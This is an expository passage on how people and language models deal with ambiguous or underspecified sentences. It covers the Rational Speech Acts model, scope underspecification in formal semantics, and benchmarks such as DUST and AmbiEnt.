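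The Rational Speech Acts model replaces these all-or-nothing steps with probabilities. Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced it in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* for games in which a listener must work out which object a speaker means. In the version Scontras and colleagues present, a literal listener takes words at face value, a speaker chooses words by predicting how that listener would understand them, and a pragmatic listener interprets words by reasoning about that speaker.

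Let s be a possible state of the world (here, the object that the speaker means) and u an utterance. P(s) is the prior, or how probable s was before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one divides the results by their total to get probabilities that add up to 1. The literal listener follows the rule

L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) × True(u, s)

where True(u, s) is 1 if u is true of s and 0 if it is not. This listener rules out every object that doesn't fit the word and otherwise keeps to the prior. The speaker follows the rule

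S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

An utterance is more useful the more probable it makes the intended object for the literal listener, and less useful the higher its cost C(u), for example its length. The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the most useful utterance. If α is 0, the speaker chooses at random. Finally, the pragmatic listener follows the rule

L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

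which is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The evidence here is that the speaker chose this utterance rather than another.

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The three objects have equal prior probabilities, no word is penalized for the effort of saying it, and α is 1. The speaker then chooses each word with a probability proportional to the probability that the literal listener assigns to the intended object after hearing that word.

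- A literal listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of ½ each. "Square" likewise leaves two objects at ½ each, but "circle" identifies the blue circle with certainty.
- A speaker who means the blue square finds "blue" and "square" equally useful, and says each with probability ½. A speaker who means the blue circle finds "circle" twice as useful as "blue", and so says "circle" with probability ⅔ and "blue" with probability ⅓.
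- A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" compares the ½ for the blue square with the ⅓ for the blue circle:

L₁(blue square | "blue") = ½ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 0.6

L₁(blue circle | "blue") = ⅓ ÷ (½ + ⅓) = 0.4

The word "blue" fits both objects equally well, but the listener favors the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". The preference is mild and depends on the model's settings. If α is 2, the blue square's probability rises to about 0.71. With the original α, if the pragmatic listener thinks the speaker is twice as likely to mention the blue circle as the blue square, the circle becomes more likely, at about 0.57.

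The same method works for the cookies. Suppose there were four and, before anyone speaks, Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from none to four. A literal listener who hears "some" gives "all four" a probability of 25 per cent. For a pragmatic listener, who knows that the speaker could have said "all", the probability is about 6 per cent, so this listener infers "but not all" as likely rather than certain. Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula contains versions of three of Grice's maxims: the speaker avoids falsehoods (Quality), prefers informative utterances (Quantity) and avoids utterances that take more effort (Manner).

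### How well the model fits people

Frank and Goodman tested the model online with sets of three objects. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and another heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group bet on the object after being told that the speaker had used a word the group didn't know. Their bets showed how much each object stood out, and the model used them as its priors. The model's predictions correlated with the listeners' bets at 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Without the cases in which the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation was still 0.87.

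Sikos and colleagues found this result less impressive than it looks. In about a third of the trials, the word fitted only one object, so nobody needed to reason about the speaker. In another 40 per cent, no amount of reasoning could have shown which object the speaker meant. Only about 17 per cent were like the blue-square game, where reasoning about the speaker favours one object. In three new experiments, a model of a literal listener with measured priors predicted people's choices as well as the full model did.

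Sikos and colleagues also discuss an earlier replication with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. When listeners heard "green", 64 per cent chose the green circle, the choice favoured by the model, which assumes that listeners reason about the speaker. When they heard "circle", only 35 per cent chose it, and the rest chose the blue circle, which stood out most. Sikos and colleagues attribute the second result to salience. But salience alone would have led only about 29 per cent of listeners to choose the green circle after "green" and 17 per cent after "circle". About twice as many chose it, which suggests that listeners reasoned about the speaker to some extent in both cases.

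Asherov, Fox and Katzir (2021), in *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification*, explain such inferences differently, arguing that grammar can supply a silent "only", so that "the crate with a banana" can mean the crate with only a banana. Their evidence includes two games from a 2014 study by Vogel and colleagues, which they restate using crates of fruit. In one game, a crate is empty, another holds a banana, and the last holds a banana and an apple. On hearing "banana", 75 per cent of listeners chose the crate with only a banana. The other game has the structure of the blue-square game: one crate holds a pear, another a banana and a pear, and the last a banana and an apple. A silent "only" cannot identify a crate here, because none has only a banana. Just 52 per cent of listeners chose the crate that reasoning about the speaker favours.

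The result is evidence against models in which listeners reason their way to a definite answer. It is weaker evidence against the probabilistic model, which, with the settings above, predicts 75 per cent in the first game and only 60 per cent in the second. A listener can also pick the right object for the wrong reason, as *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning* (2023) points out about reference games.

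### Where the priors and alternatives come from

Frank and Goodman measured the priors because they had no method for calculating them. The model therefore predicts one set of human judgments partly from another, and does not explain why one object stands out more than another. The basic model also assumes that speaker and listener share the same priors, although they may expect different things.

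Listeners sometimes revise their expectations about a situation when a remark is odd. People expect marbles thrown into a pool to sink, so someone who says "Some of the marbles sank" seems to imply that something unusual happened. In the basic model, the listener keeps the original expectation and concludes that all the marbles probably sank. Degen and colleagues found in 2015 that people's expectations affected their interpretations less than in the basic model. A version in which the listener can decide that the situation is abnormal fitted participants' answers better.

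The model's predictions also depend on which alternatives the speaker is assumed to have. In the blue-square game, the experimenter decides what the speaker can say. If the speaker could also say "blue square" or "blue circle" just as easily, the probability of the blue square after "blue" would drop from 0.6 to about 0.56. A real speaker could also point, or say "the one on the left". Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no settled way of choosing the alternatives. Degen sees this flexibility as an advantage, because researchers can use the model to test which alternatives people consider. For example, people find "some" less natural for a small number of things when they have words such as "two" and "three" in mind, and the model predicts this once the alternatives include number words.

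The model gives the best answer to a problem but does not describe what happens in a hearer's head. Working out that answer exactly becomes impractical when there are many possible meanings and utterances. Most versions also interpret only complete utterances, whereas people start interpreting at the first word.

### Do people settle on one reading at once?

If people interpret a sentence word by word, then at a word with several senses they must either choose one or wait for more information. In 1990, the psychologists Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner compared words with related senses, such as "newspaper" (a printed copy or the company that publishes it), with words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank" (a lender or the side of a river). According to Bunt and Muskens's summary of the results, readers often left related senses unresolved until later information in the sentence showed which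 was meant, but had to choose between unrelated meanings at once and backtrack if they chose wrongly.

A plausible reason is that the senses of "newspaper" have enough in common for a reader to keep reading without choosing between them, whereas the lender and riverside senses of "bank" share almost nothing. Steven Frisson supports this view in a 2009 review of eye-tracking studies, arguing that readers first give a word with related senses an underspecified meaning, then use the context to narrow it to a particular sense.

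Readers can also leave grammar unresolved. In "the maid of the princess who scratched herself", either woman may have done the scratching. Swets and colleagues studied such sentences in 2008 and found that readers got through ambiguous ones faster than unambiguous ones, which is hard to explain if they were stopping to choose a meaning. Readers who expected questions about who did what took more care than those who expected only superficial ones. Dwivedi (2013), in *Interpreting Quantifier Scope Ambiguity*, takes the study to show that readers are strategic and, for some constructions, work out the details only when the task requires it.

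People treat pronouns similarly in conversation. If someone asks for an engine to be coupled to a wagon and then says "send it to the next town", "it" may mean the engine, the wagon or both, but the engine and wagon will arrive together in any case. Massimo Poesio, Uwe Reyle and Rosemary Stevenson looked for such cases in recorded dialogues. Bunt and Muskens report that the three researchers found pronouns that the hearer apparently had too little evidence to resolve but did not seem to find odd. Bunt and Muskens conclude that people resolve ambiguity only as far as the circumstances require, and that speakers count on this.

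### Default readings

When people have to choose a reading and the context doesn't help, they fall back on a default. They do this with sentences that contain both "every" and "a". In a 1993 study by Kurtzman and MacDonald, which Dwivedi describes, people read "Every kid climbed a tree" and then judged possible continuations. They preferred "The trees were in the park" to "The tree was in the park" about 77 per cent of the time. They took the sentence to mean that each child climbed a different tree, or at least that there were several trees.

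One grammatical explanation is that readers interpret "every" before "a" because it comes first. But Dwivedi found that the preference varies greatly between sentences with the same grammar. In an earlier test, people chose the plural continuation 74 per cent of the time overall, but between 20 and 100 per cent for individual sentences. The figure was close to 100 per cent for a sentence about children climbing trees and about 50 per cent for "Every jeweller appraised a diamond". Word order can't explain this difference, but knowledge of the world can, since several jewellers might well examine the same stone. Recent experience also affects the choice. In a study by Raffray and Pickering, people chose the plural reading 69 instead of 77 per cent of the time if they had just seen a picture showing the singular reading of a similar sentence.

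Dwivedi then tested whether readers compute such defaults as they read. Eighty people read, word by word, pairs of sentences such as "Every kid climbed a tree. The tree was in the park." The first sentences all strongly favoured the plural reading, so a singular continuation should have slowed readers who had computed that default, but it didn't. Dwivedi infers that they had not worked out how many trees there were. A missing effect is weak evidence by itself, but in a second experiment, 48 people had to answer "How many trees were climbed?", and they took about 60 milliseconds longer to read the last word of singular continuations than of plural ones.

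Although readers had just seen "The tree was in the park", only 47 per cent of their answers said that the children had climbed one tree. The figure was 42 per cent for jewellers and diamonds, where people had no strong expectation either way. Dwivedi concludes that readers first guess quickly from world knowledge, and work through the grammar, which favours "several", only when they have to answer a question.

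Some of the errors had nothing to do with ambiguity, since 29 per cent of the answers were wrong even after the unambiguous "Every kid climbed that tree". But the ambiguous versions lowered accuracy by a further 24 percentage points for sentences like the one about the trees and 29 for those like the one about the diamonds. Many readers evidently kept their default reading even though the next sentence contradicted it.

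### Misjudging what the speaker knows

Hearers also go wrong by using information that the speaker doesn't have. In an experiment that Keysar and colleagues published in 2000, hearers followed a speaker's instructions to move objects around a set of shelves that stood between them. Some compartments had backs that hid their contents from the speaker. When the speaker asked for "the small candle", the hearer could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the speaker, who therefore couldn't have meant it. Hearers still often looked at it first, and sometimes reached for it. The speakers in Keysar's work with Henly likewise relied on their own point of view when they overestimated how well they had conveyed their meaning.

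Hearers take some account of who is speaking. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) reports that listeners in a reference game with child and adult speakers interpret messages differently depending on how well they think the speaker can reason. This is sensible because the inference from "blue" to the blue square works only if the speaker would have thought of saying "circle".

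### Repair

When hearers notice that they have not understood, they can signal the problem, and the speaker fixes it. Linguists call this other-initiated repair. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues studied informal conversations between family and friends in 12 languages from eight families, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of recordings, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

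Three kinds of signal accounted for an average of 92 per cent of cases in each language:

- An open request, such as "Huh?", indicates a problem without locating it. The speaker usually repeats the remark.
- A restricted request, such as "Who?", asks about a particular part, which the speaker then repeats or clarifies.
- A restricted offer, such as "She had a boy?", proposes an interpretation, which the speaker can confirm with a "yes".

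"Huh?" takes the least effort from the hearer but leaves most of the work to the speaker. Dingemanse and colleagues found that people instead tend to choose the most specific signal of trouble they can. They estimate that open requests like "Huh?" make up 39 per cent of signals under ordinary conditions, 78 per cent when there was noise during the remark, and 76 per cent when the hearer was busy with something else. The share is higher in the last two cases because a person who missed the whole remark can't ask about part of it. If one attempt at repair fails, the next is usually more specific. Repair also takes little effort, since the signal and the answer together are on average about as long as the remark that caused the trouble.

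These figures support the view that speakers can leave things out because a hearer can easily ask for whatever is missing. They don't show how often omissions cause trouble, because many of the repairs deal with remarks the hearer didn't hear clearly. They also exclude misunderstandings that nobody noticed, such as when a hearer confidently picks the wrong candle.

Repair also depends on the speaker being there to respond. People on the discussion site Reddit write to strangers and may not come back to read the replies. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) found that users commonly start repairs but often don't complete them.

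## How formal semantics represents an unresolved meaning

Early language-processing systems translated sentences into logical formulas. A formula has a definite structure, so the program had to settle questions that readers may leave open, such as whether several children climbed the same tree or different trees. The obvious method was to generate every reading and then choose one.

Poesio's *Semantic Ambiguity and Perceived Ambiguity* illustrates how quickly readings multiply with the sentence "A politician can fool most voters on most issues most of the time ...". Each half contains four quantified phrases, which have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible scope orders, so the two halves together allow up to 24 × 24 = 576 readings. Poesio counts every ordering of the scope-taking parts of the whole sentence, which gives a figure in the hundreds of thousands. Since people understand the sentence without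 effort, they are unlikely to go through all of these readings.

Grammar rules out some scope orders. "Every researcher of a company saw most samples" has five readings, not six, because "a company" is part of the description of the researchers. When "every" has scope over "a company", that phrase has to stay inside the description, so "most samples" can't take scope between them. Even with such restrictions, the English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar, produces several million readings per sentence on average for a collection of tourism texts, according to *Computing weakest readings* (Koller and Thater, 2010).

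The average overstates the problem because a few sentences account for most of the total. *Regular tree grammars as a formalism for scope underspecification* (Koller, Regneri and Thater, 2008) reports a median of 56 readings for the same collection. Many of the readings also mean the same thing. One sentence, about pitching tents behind a small hillside, has 480 readings but only two distinct meanings. The grammar treats every noun phrase, even a name, as taking scope, so it produces about 65,000 readings for "But that would give us all day Tuesday to be there", an example from *Underspecification* (Pinkal and Koller, 2005). People don't need to consider distinctions that don't affect the meaning, but a program that lists readings has to generate the redundant ones before it can discard them.

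### Pieces, slots and constraints

One shortcut is to ignore scope and list the parts of the meaning. This suits machine translation, where scope seldom affects the result. But Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005) point out in *Minimal Recursion Semantics* that "Every white horse is old" and "Every old horse is white" would then have the same list. A usable representation has to record which parts belong together while leaving the order of the quantifiers open.

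Take "Every student read a book". As with Egg's sentence about women and men, there are two readings:

∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ read(x, y)))

∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → read(x, y)))

In the first, each student read some book or other. In the second, there is one book that they all read. Hole Semantics, which Bos (1996), in *Predicate Logic Unplugged*, set out, represents both at once. It cuts the formulas into labelled pieces and leaves a slot, or hole, wherever another piece can go:

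l₁: ∀x (student(x) → h₁)

l₂: ∃y (book(y) ∧ h₂)

l₃: read(x, y)

Here l₁, l₂ and l₃ are labels, and h₁ and h₂ are slots. A further slot, h₀, stands for the whole sentence. The constraints require all the pieces to end up somewhere inside h₀, and l₃ to end up somewhere inside both h₁ and h₂. So "read" must be in the scope of both quantifiers, but either quantifier may be in the scope of the other.

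To recover a reading, one puts exactly one piece into each slot. The first reading takes three steps:

1. Put l₁ into h₀. The formula is now ∀x (student(x) → h₁).
2. Put l₂ into h₁, which gives ∀x (student(x) → ∃y (book(y) ∧ h₂)). If l₃ went into h₁ instead, the only slot left for l₂ would be the one inside l₂ itself.
3. Put l₃ into h₂, which completes the formula.

The second reading starts from the other quantifier:

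1. Put l₂ into h₀. The formula is now ∃y (book(y) ∧ h₂).
2. Put l₁ into h₂, which gives ∃y (book(y) ∧ ∀x (student(x) → h₁)).
3. Put l₃ into h₁.

There is no third reading. A formula that started with l₃ would have no slot for the other two pieces.

In this example the pieces fit together in only two ways even without the constraints on l₃, but other sentences need such constraints. If the pieces of "Every nephew of some famous politician runs" could go into any slot that kept the formula well formed, one of the resulting formulas would mean that everyone who runs is a nephew of some famous politician. Copestake and colleagues exclude this reading by requiring the piece for "nephew" to stay in the part of the formula that determines whom "every" is about.

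Minimal Recursion Semantics also uses labels and slots, but writes the pieces as a flat list. Underspecified Discourse Representation Theory and dominance constraints use the same idea. Quasi-Logical Form, an older approach, leaves the quantifiers where they stand in the sentence, roughly as read(every student, a book), and a separate procedure later pulls them out in either order. Egg notes that in such systems the representation alone may not determine which readings exist, because the procedure also helps determine them.

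The representation of an unresolved sentence lists what the speaker may have meant, and the hearer doesn't know which of these meanings the speaker intended. Someone who says "Kermit croaked" means either that Kermit made a frog's noise or that Kermit died. Nobody who says it means that Kermit did one or the other. Poesio calls it the disjunction fallacy to treat an unresolved sentence as a claim that one or another of its readings is true.

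### Working with an unresolved meaning

An underspecified representation can be much smaller than a list of the readings it covers. The most ambiguous sentence in the tourism collection has about 4.5 trillion readings. Koller and Thater store them as a tree grammar, a set of formula-building rules that lets readings share their common parts. The grammar has about 75,000 rules, and a computer can build it in a few seconds.

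A program can also wait for more information before choosing a reading. Pinkal and Koller give the example "Every student must speak two foreign languages". If the next sentence is "These languages are taught at our department", the speaker has two particular languages in mind. If it refers instead to a list of twenty admissible languages, each student may choose a different pair. A program that kept both readings can then drop one, but a program that guessed early may have to start again.

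Some conclusions can be drawn without choosing a reading. For "Every student read a book", the reading that allows different books is weaker, because it is true whenever the single-book reading is. A program that relies only on the weaker reading won't draw a false conclusion from a true statement, whichever reading the speaker meant. If the speaker meant a single book, though, the program won't capture that. Koller and Thater developed a fast method for approximating the weakest readings and tried it on 624 sentences from the tourism collection. It left an average of 4.5 readings per sentence, and at most two for over 80 per cent of the sentences.

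Some conclusions follow from only one reading of an ambiguous sentence. *Expressiveness and Complexity in Underspecified Semantics* (Fox and Lappin, 2010) gives the example "Every student in the class did not show up yesterday". If "every" has scope over "not", no student came, but if "not" has scope over "every", some students may have come. In another example, a quiz host says that two Toronto Maple Leafs players took part in every World Hockey Championship final for ten years, and then asks which ones. The contestant has to decide whether the answer is one pair of players or as many as ten pairs.

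### What the representations leave out

Labels and slots can only rearrange pieces that are already in the sentence, and in "They put the flowers there" the missing place is not among them. Bunt (2008), in *Semantic Underspecification: Which Technique for What Purpose?*, compared the available techniques across some twenty sources of incomplete meaning and found that each handles only a few of them. The main divisions are these:

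| What is unresolved | Example | Suitable technique |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every student read a book | Labels, slots and constraints |
| What a pronoun or pointing word refers to | Did you see her? | A variable to fill from the context |
| The relation between two nouns | Boston office | A variable that stands for the relation |
| The sense or precision of a word | American car, American city | An ambiguous term, with a list of its possible values |
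| Whether things act together or separately | These machines will lift the platform | A special term with one value for each way of acting |

Bunt concludes that a general system would have to combine several techniques. Even then, a variable for "there" records only that a place is missing, and the system needs another way to identify that place as the windowsill. Vague words are harder still, because there may be no finite list of readings to represent. In one of Bunt's examples, a painter using a light green and a dark green is told to paint a window frame green. "Green" is too imprecise here, although it would be adequate in most other conversations, and no dictionary could list in advance every distinction a job might require.

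These systems also have a gap in how they represent scope. A formalism is expressively complete if it can represent every set of readings that might remain after context has excluded some. Ebert (2003) defined this property formally in *On the Expressive Completeness of Underspecified Representations* and found that several formalisms lack it. Ebert's 2005 doctoral thesis extended the criticism to most systems in use, including Hole Semantics and Minimal Recursion Semantics.

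Fox and Lappin repeat the thesis's example, "Every market manager showed five sales representatives a sample". The three quantified phrases have six possible orders. Suppose the context excludes only the order with "a sample" highest, "five sales representatives" next and "every market manager" lowest. The usual constraints each place one phrase above another, and a representation can contain several, all of which must hold. But a single constraint excludes three of the six orders, and adding more leaves two or one. Leaving all five remaining orders would instead require an "or" between two constraints, one placing "every market manager" above "five sales representatives" and the other placing "five sales representatives" above "a sample".

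One could add "or" to the constraint language, but Ebert also proved that no expressively complete formalism can always be compact. In the worst case, such a formalism's representations grow exponentially with the number of scope-taking phrases, which defeats their purpose. Koller and colleagues accept the proof but are less troubled by the worst case than Ebert is. Their tree grammars are expressively complete, and the ones they computed from real sentences stayed small.

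The example about the sales representatives is artificial, and it is hard to think of a conversation that would exclude exactly that order. Koller and colleagues still found a use for the extra expressive power, which was to remove readings that duplicate the meaning of others. Their method removed every duplicate in 96 per cent of the sentences they tested, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier method. For 28 per cent of the sentences, the new method produced representations of a kind that the earlier one could not.

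Fox and Lappin object more generally that producing all the readings from a compact representation can still take exponential time. They argue that this is not just a matter of implementation, because a theory of ambiguity has to explain how people arrive at actual meanings. But a hearer rarely needs all the readings. With constraints of the simple "above" type, a program can find one permissible reading in time proportional to the size of the representation. Fox and Lappin reject this as a general solution because such constraints are expressively incomplete. For ordinary understanding, the more serious drawback is that the reading found may not be the one the speaker meant. Poesio had already remarked that the real difficulty was choosing among interpretations, most of which are plausible. In 2010, Koller and Thater still knew of no method developed far enough to make that choice for the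 sentences in their collection.

### What language models do instead

Training on large amounts of text biases language models toward some readings of a sentence over others, but the models have no explicit record of which choices remain open. A model converts the words of a prompt into long lists of numbers, called its internal states, and uses them to calculate a probability for each possible continuation. This process doesn't require the model to list the readings of a sentence or mark which ones the context has excluded.

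Suppose that, after "Every student read a book", a model gives "The book was" a probability of 3 per cent and "The books were" 1 per cent. Most of the remaining probability goes to continuations that fit both readings. The difference favours the reading with a single book, but it doesn't mean that this reading is three times as likely as the other under the model, because people who have one book in mind may be more inclined to go on talking about it.

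Hole Semantics and language models have different weaknesses. With Hole Semantics, one can count the readings, delete one and check that it is gone, but for "there" the method only marks that a meaning is missing. A language model handles scope, pronouns and "Boston office" with the same mechanism, and draws on what it has learned about offices and books. But its developers have no list of readings to check for omissions, and further context usually makes a reading less probable without ruling it out.

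Having a model translate sentences into logic makes its readings explicit. In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) used templates to build a test covering five kinds of ambiguity, including scope. Each sentence has more than one correct formula, and the test measures whether a model spreads its probability over the correct formulas or puts nearly all of it on one. The models of the time were poor at representing both readings unless the prompt made the ambiguity apparent. When the examples in the prompt included both readings of a type of sentence, the models reproduced the mixture well.

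Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Disambiguate First, Parse Later*, found a similar bias in newer models that turn questions into database queries. Given an ambiguous question, the models typically produced only the interpretations they were biased toward. Saparina and Lapata had a model write those interpretations in ordinary English, then used a second model, trained for the purpose, to add the missing ones. Each interpretation was then translated into a query. This method returns to the old strategy of listing the readings, which is practical here because an ambiguous database question usually has only a few that matter.

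## How language models interpret underspecified sentences

Researchers infer how a language model interprets a sentence from its probabilities or its answers, because it has no list of readings they can inspect. They look for two abilities: detecting that a sentence leaves something open, and interpreting it without committing to more than the words and context support. People can have either ability without the other. A proofreader may flag "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag" as ambiguous without caring who had the bag. A casual reader may assume that Danny had it without noticing that it could have been Andrei.

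Researchers can test both abilities with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to a token after the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. To test for noticing, one can compare the perplexity of a true statement about a sentence's ambiguity with that of a false one. To test interpretation, one can compare continuations that fit different readings.

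### DUST's labelled prompts

DUST, the dataset by Wildenburg and colleagues, contains 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each with a more specified counterpart. About three-quarters come from wikiHow revisions in which an editor inserted missing words. Most of the others have ambiguous pronouns, and about 200 have ambiguities of scope, attachment or ellipsis.

The sentence about Andrei, Danny and the yellow bag has a more specified counterpart, "Andrei looked at Danny while holding a yellow bag", in which Andrei has the bag. The labelled-prompt test puts both sentences into one prompt, which labels the first as underspecified and the second as its more specified counterpart. A second version swaps the two sentences, so the labels are wrong. The model passes if the correctly labelled version has the lower perplexity. Both versions contain the same words, so a model can't pass just because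 one sentence has rarer words.

Wildenburg and colleagues varied the order and the labels, using "ambiguous" or "contains little information" in some prompts, and made 33,968 comparisons in total. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, was right in 74 per cent of them, Llama 2 in 65 per cent, OPT in 55 per cent and GPT-2 in 53 per cent. A fifth model, FLAN-T5, did no better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Mistral was right every time on "Danny looked at Andrei moving a green chair", which has the same structure as the sentence about the bag. Llama 2 was right three-quarters of the time on that sentence, and OPT half the time.

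Mistral's score is better than it looks, because the models averaged only 75 per cent when Wildenburg and colleagues used the same method for an easier task, telling very positive sentences from very negative ones. But in most DUST pairs the specified sentence is the original with words added, so a model could often succeed by treating the longer sentence as the more specified one. Wildenburg and colleagues also suspect that models may use the difficulty of parsing a sentence as a stand-in for underspecification.

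Some of the errors may reflect problems with the dataset. OPT, Llama 2 and Mistral were each right only a quarter of the time on a sentence that contains "Sue beat Sally because she had such a bad start". DUST counts it as underspecified because "she" could grammatically be either woman, but anyone who knows how races work will understand that Sally had the bad start. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen these sentences in training, as they come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a well-known test of pronoun interpretation.

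### DUST's continuation test

People who use language models often write underspecified sentences but seldom ask whether a sentence is underspecified. Wildenburg and colleagues therefore also tested how models interpret such sentences when underspecification isn't mentioned. They ran this test on about a tenth of the dataset, using only ambiguous sentences.

For the sentence about the bag, the two continuations are "Andrei had a yellow bag" and "Danny had a yellow bag". The test measures the difference between their perplexities, ignoring which is lower. After the ambiguous sentence the difference should be small, because either man may have the bag. After "while holding a yellow bag" it should be large. These are the differences for three ways of joining the continuation to the sentence:

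| Connector | Model | After the ambiguous sentence | After the specified sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | OPT | 20.49 | 13.77 |
| None | Llama 2 | 2.26 | 2.74 |
| None | Mistral | 48.51 | 32.61 |
| "That is" | OPT | 5.07 | 6.03 |
| "That is" | Llama 2 | 2.42 | 5.54 |
| "That is" | Mistral | 12.81 | 13.32 |
| "Therefore, it is more likely that" | OPT | 1.47 | 1.34 |
| "Therefore, it is more likely that" | Llama 2 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
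| "Therefore, it is more likely that" | Mistral | 2.91 | 5.84 |

The last column has the larger number in only five of the nine rows, though it should in all of them. The results for the other sentences were just as noisy. No model had significantly weaker preferences after underspecified sentences than after specified ones.

Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that the models give underspecified sentences a single default reading. But the models also did badly on the specified sentences. With no connector, only the smaller Llama 2 model favoured the right continuation of a specified sentence more often than chance. If a model shows no sign of understanding that Andrei had the bag, the strength of its preference after that sentence is a poor measure of certainty. Wildenburg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The test shows that the models of 2023 interpreted such sentences badly,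 but not that they had settled on one reading.

### Should a model treat the readings as equally likely?

Wildenburg and colleagues assumed that an ideal model would assign about equal probability to both continuations of an ambiguous sentence. They worry about systems that pick a reading arbitrarily and act on it. If someone asks a household assistant "Can I hang the painting with the cup?", the answer may be yes if the painting shows a cup, but should be no if the person means to use the cup to hang it.

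The main objection is that people don't treat readings as equally likely either, as the experiments on "Every kid climbed a tree" showed. A model trained to predict text should reflect this. If people who write that sentence nearly always go on to mention several trees, a model that gives the same probability to a continuation mentioning only one tree predicts badly.

Wildenburg and colleagues reply that they tested both readings of each sentence, so they expect the effects of default readings to cancel out. They do cancel out for the explicit sentences, but not for the ambiguous ones. Suppose that a model's default favours Danny as the owner of the bag by 5 points, and that explicit wording adds 20 points in favour of whichever man it names. The model then favours the named owner by 25 points when the sentence gives Danny the bag and by 15 when it gives Andrei the bag. These average 20,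 so the default cancels out. After the ambiguous sentence, however, the model still favours Danny by 5 points. Because the test ignores the direction of the preference, a default for Andrei in another sentence can't offset this.

Still, 5 is much less than 20. A default reading explains why a model has some preference after an ambiguous sentence, but not why that preference should be as strong as after a specified one, unless the default is so strong that explicit wording adds little. That may be true of the example of the children and their trees. The objection therefore rules out equal probabilities as the ideal, but it is weaker against the comparison between ambiguous and specified sentences.

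Human judgements of the same sentences would show how strong each default is. If 80 per cent of people thought that Danny had the bag, a model that gave the two readings probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent would match them, while one that gave them 99 and 1 per cent would be too confident that he had it. People would also have to rate their confidence, because the percentages alone don't distinguish a group of people who each lean towards Danny from one in which most are certain of Danny and the rest are certain of Andrei.

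*Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models interpret ambiguous pronouns. In "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", "he" is probably Matthew, since Joshua would not need to hear about his own actions. "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter" gives no such clue. People and models answered on a five-point scale from "definitely" one person to "definitely" the other, with "mostly ambiguous" in the middle. People chose answers closer to the middle when the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did so only slightly, and Llama 3.1 70B did not adjust.

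Repeated answers to the same sentence show a similar pattern. People gave matching answers 21.6 per cent of the time for the clearer sentences and 9.4 per cent for the ambiguous ones, a drop of about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o's figure fell by only 3 points, from 43.5 to 40.4 per cent, and Llama's by 2. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures measure agreement between different people, while the model figures come from three runs of one system. The results from the five-point scale don't have this problem, and they make the study better evidence of unwarranted commitment than DUST's continuation test. Shore and colleagues also found that simple prompts could get the models to resolve clear pronouns or to detect ambiguous ones, but not to do both well at once.

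### AmbiEnt and the study of scope

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, defined ambiguity by its effect on what follows from a sentence. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of sentences, with labels for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. "John and Anna are married" contradicts "John and Anna are not a couple" if they are married to each other, but not if each is married to someone else. About a third of the pairs are ambiguous in this way, and the dataset includes a rewrite of the ambiguous sentence for each reading.

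Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to write out the readings and their consequences, and crowdworkers judged it correct on 32 per cent of 50 examples. ChatGPT scored 18 per cent and the other models 10 per cent or less. Crowdworkers also endorsed, 90 per cent of the time, the dataset's own rewrites, which linguistics students had written and the researchers had revised. Liu and colleagues use this figure as the score for people, but nobody measured how well ordinary people write out the readings themselves.

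GPT-4's true-or-false answers are harder to excuse because they often contradict each other. For 76 per cent of pairs of readings, it accepted that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second.

Liu and colleagues also tested continuations, with a more lenient standard than DUST's. "The novel has not been banned in many schools" can mean that many schools allow the novel, or that few if any ban it. The researchers had a model write 100 continuations of an unambiguous rewrite of one reading. They then measured how much less probable those continuations were after the ambiguous original. If a is the ambiguous sentence, d the rewrite and c₁ to c_N the continuations, the average loss is

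(1/N) Σ log [P(cⱼ | d) ÷ P(cⱼ | a)]

The model passes if this loss is smaller for every real reading than for a distractor, which is the ambiguous sentence with one noun changed, for example "libraries" instead of "schools". A model can therefore give one reading more probability and still pass, as long as it leaves enough for the other. FLAN-T5 passed on 81 per cent of sentences, and the weakest of the four models tested passed on 69 per cent. Guessing would give 33 per cent. Yet FLAN-T5 did no better than chance on DUST's labelled prompts, so a model's predictions can evidently allow for several readings even when it cannot label a sentence as ambiguous.

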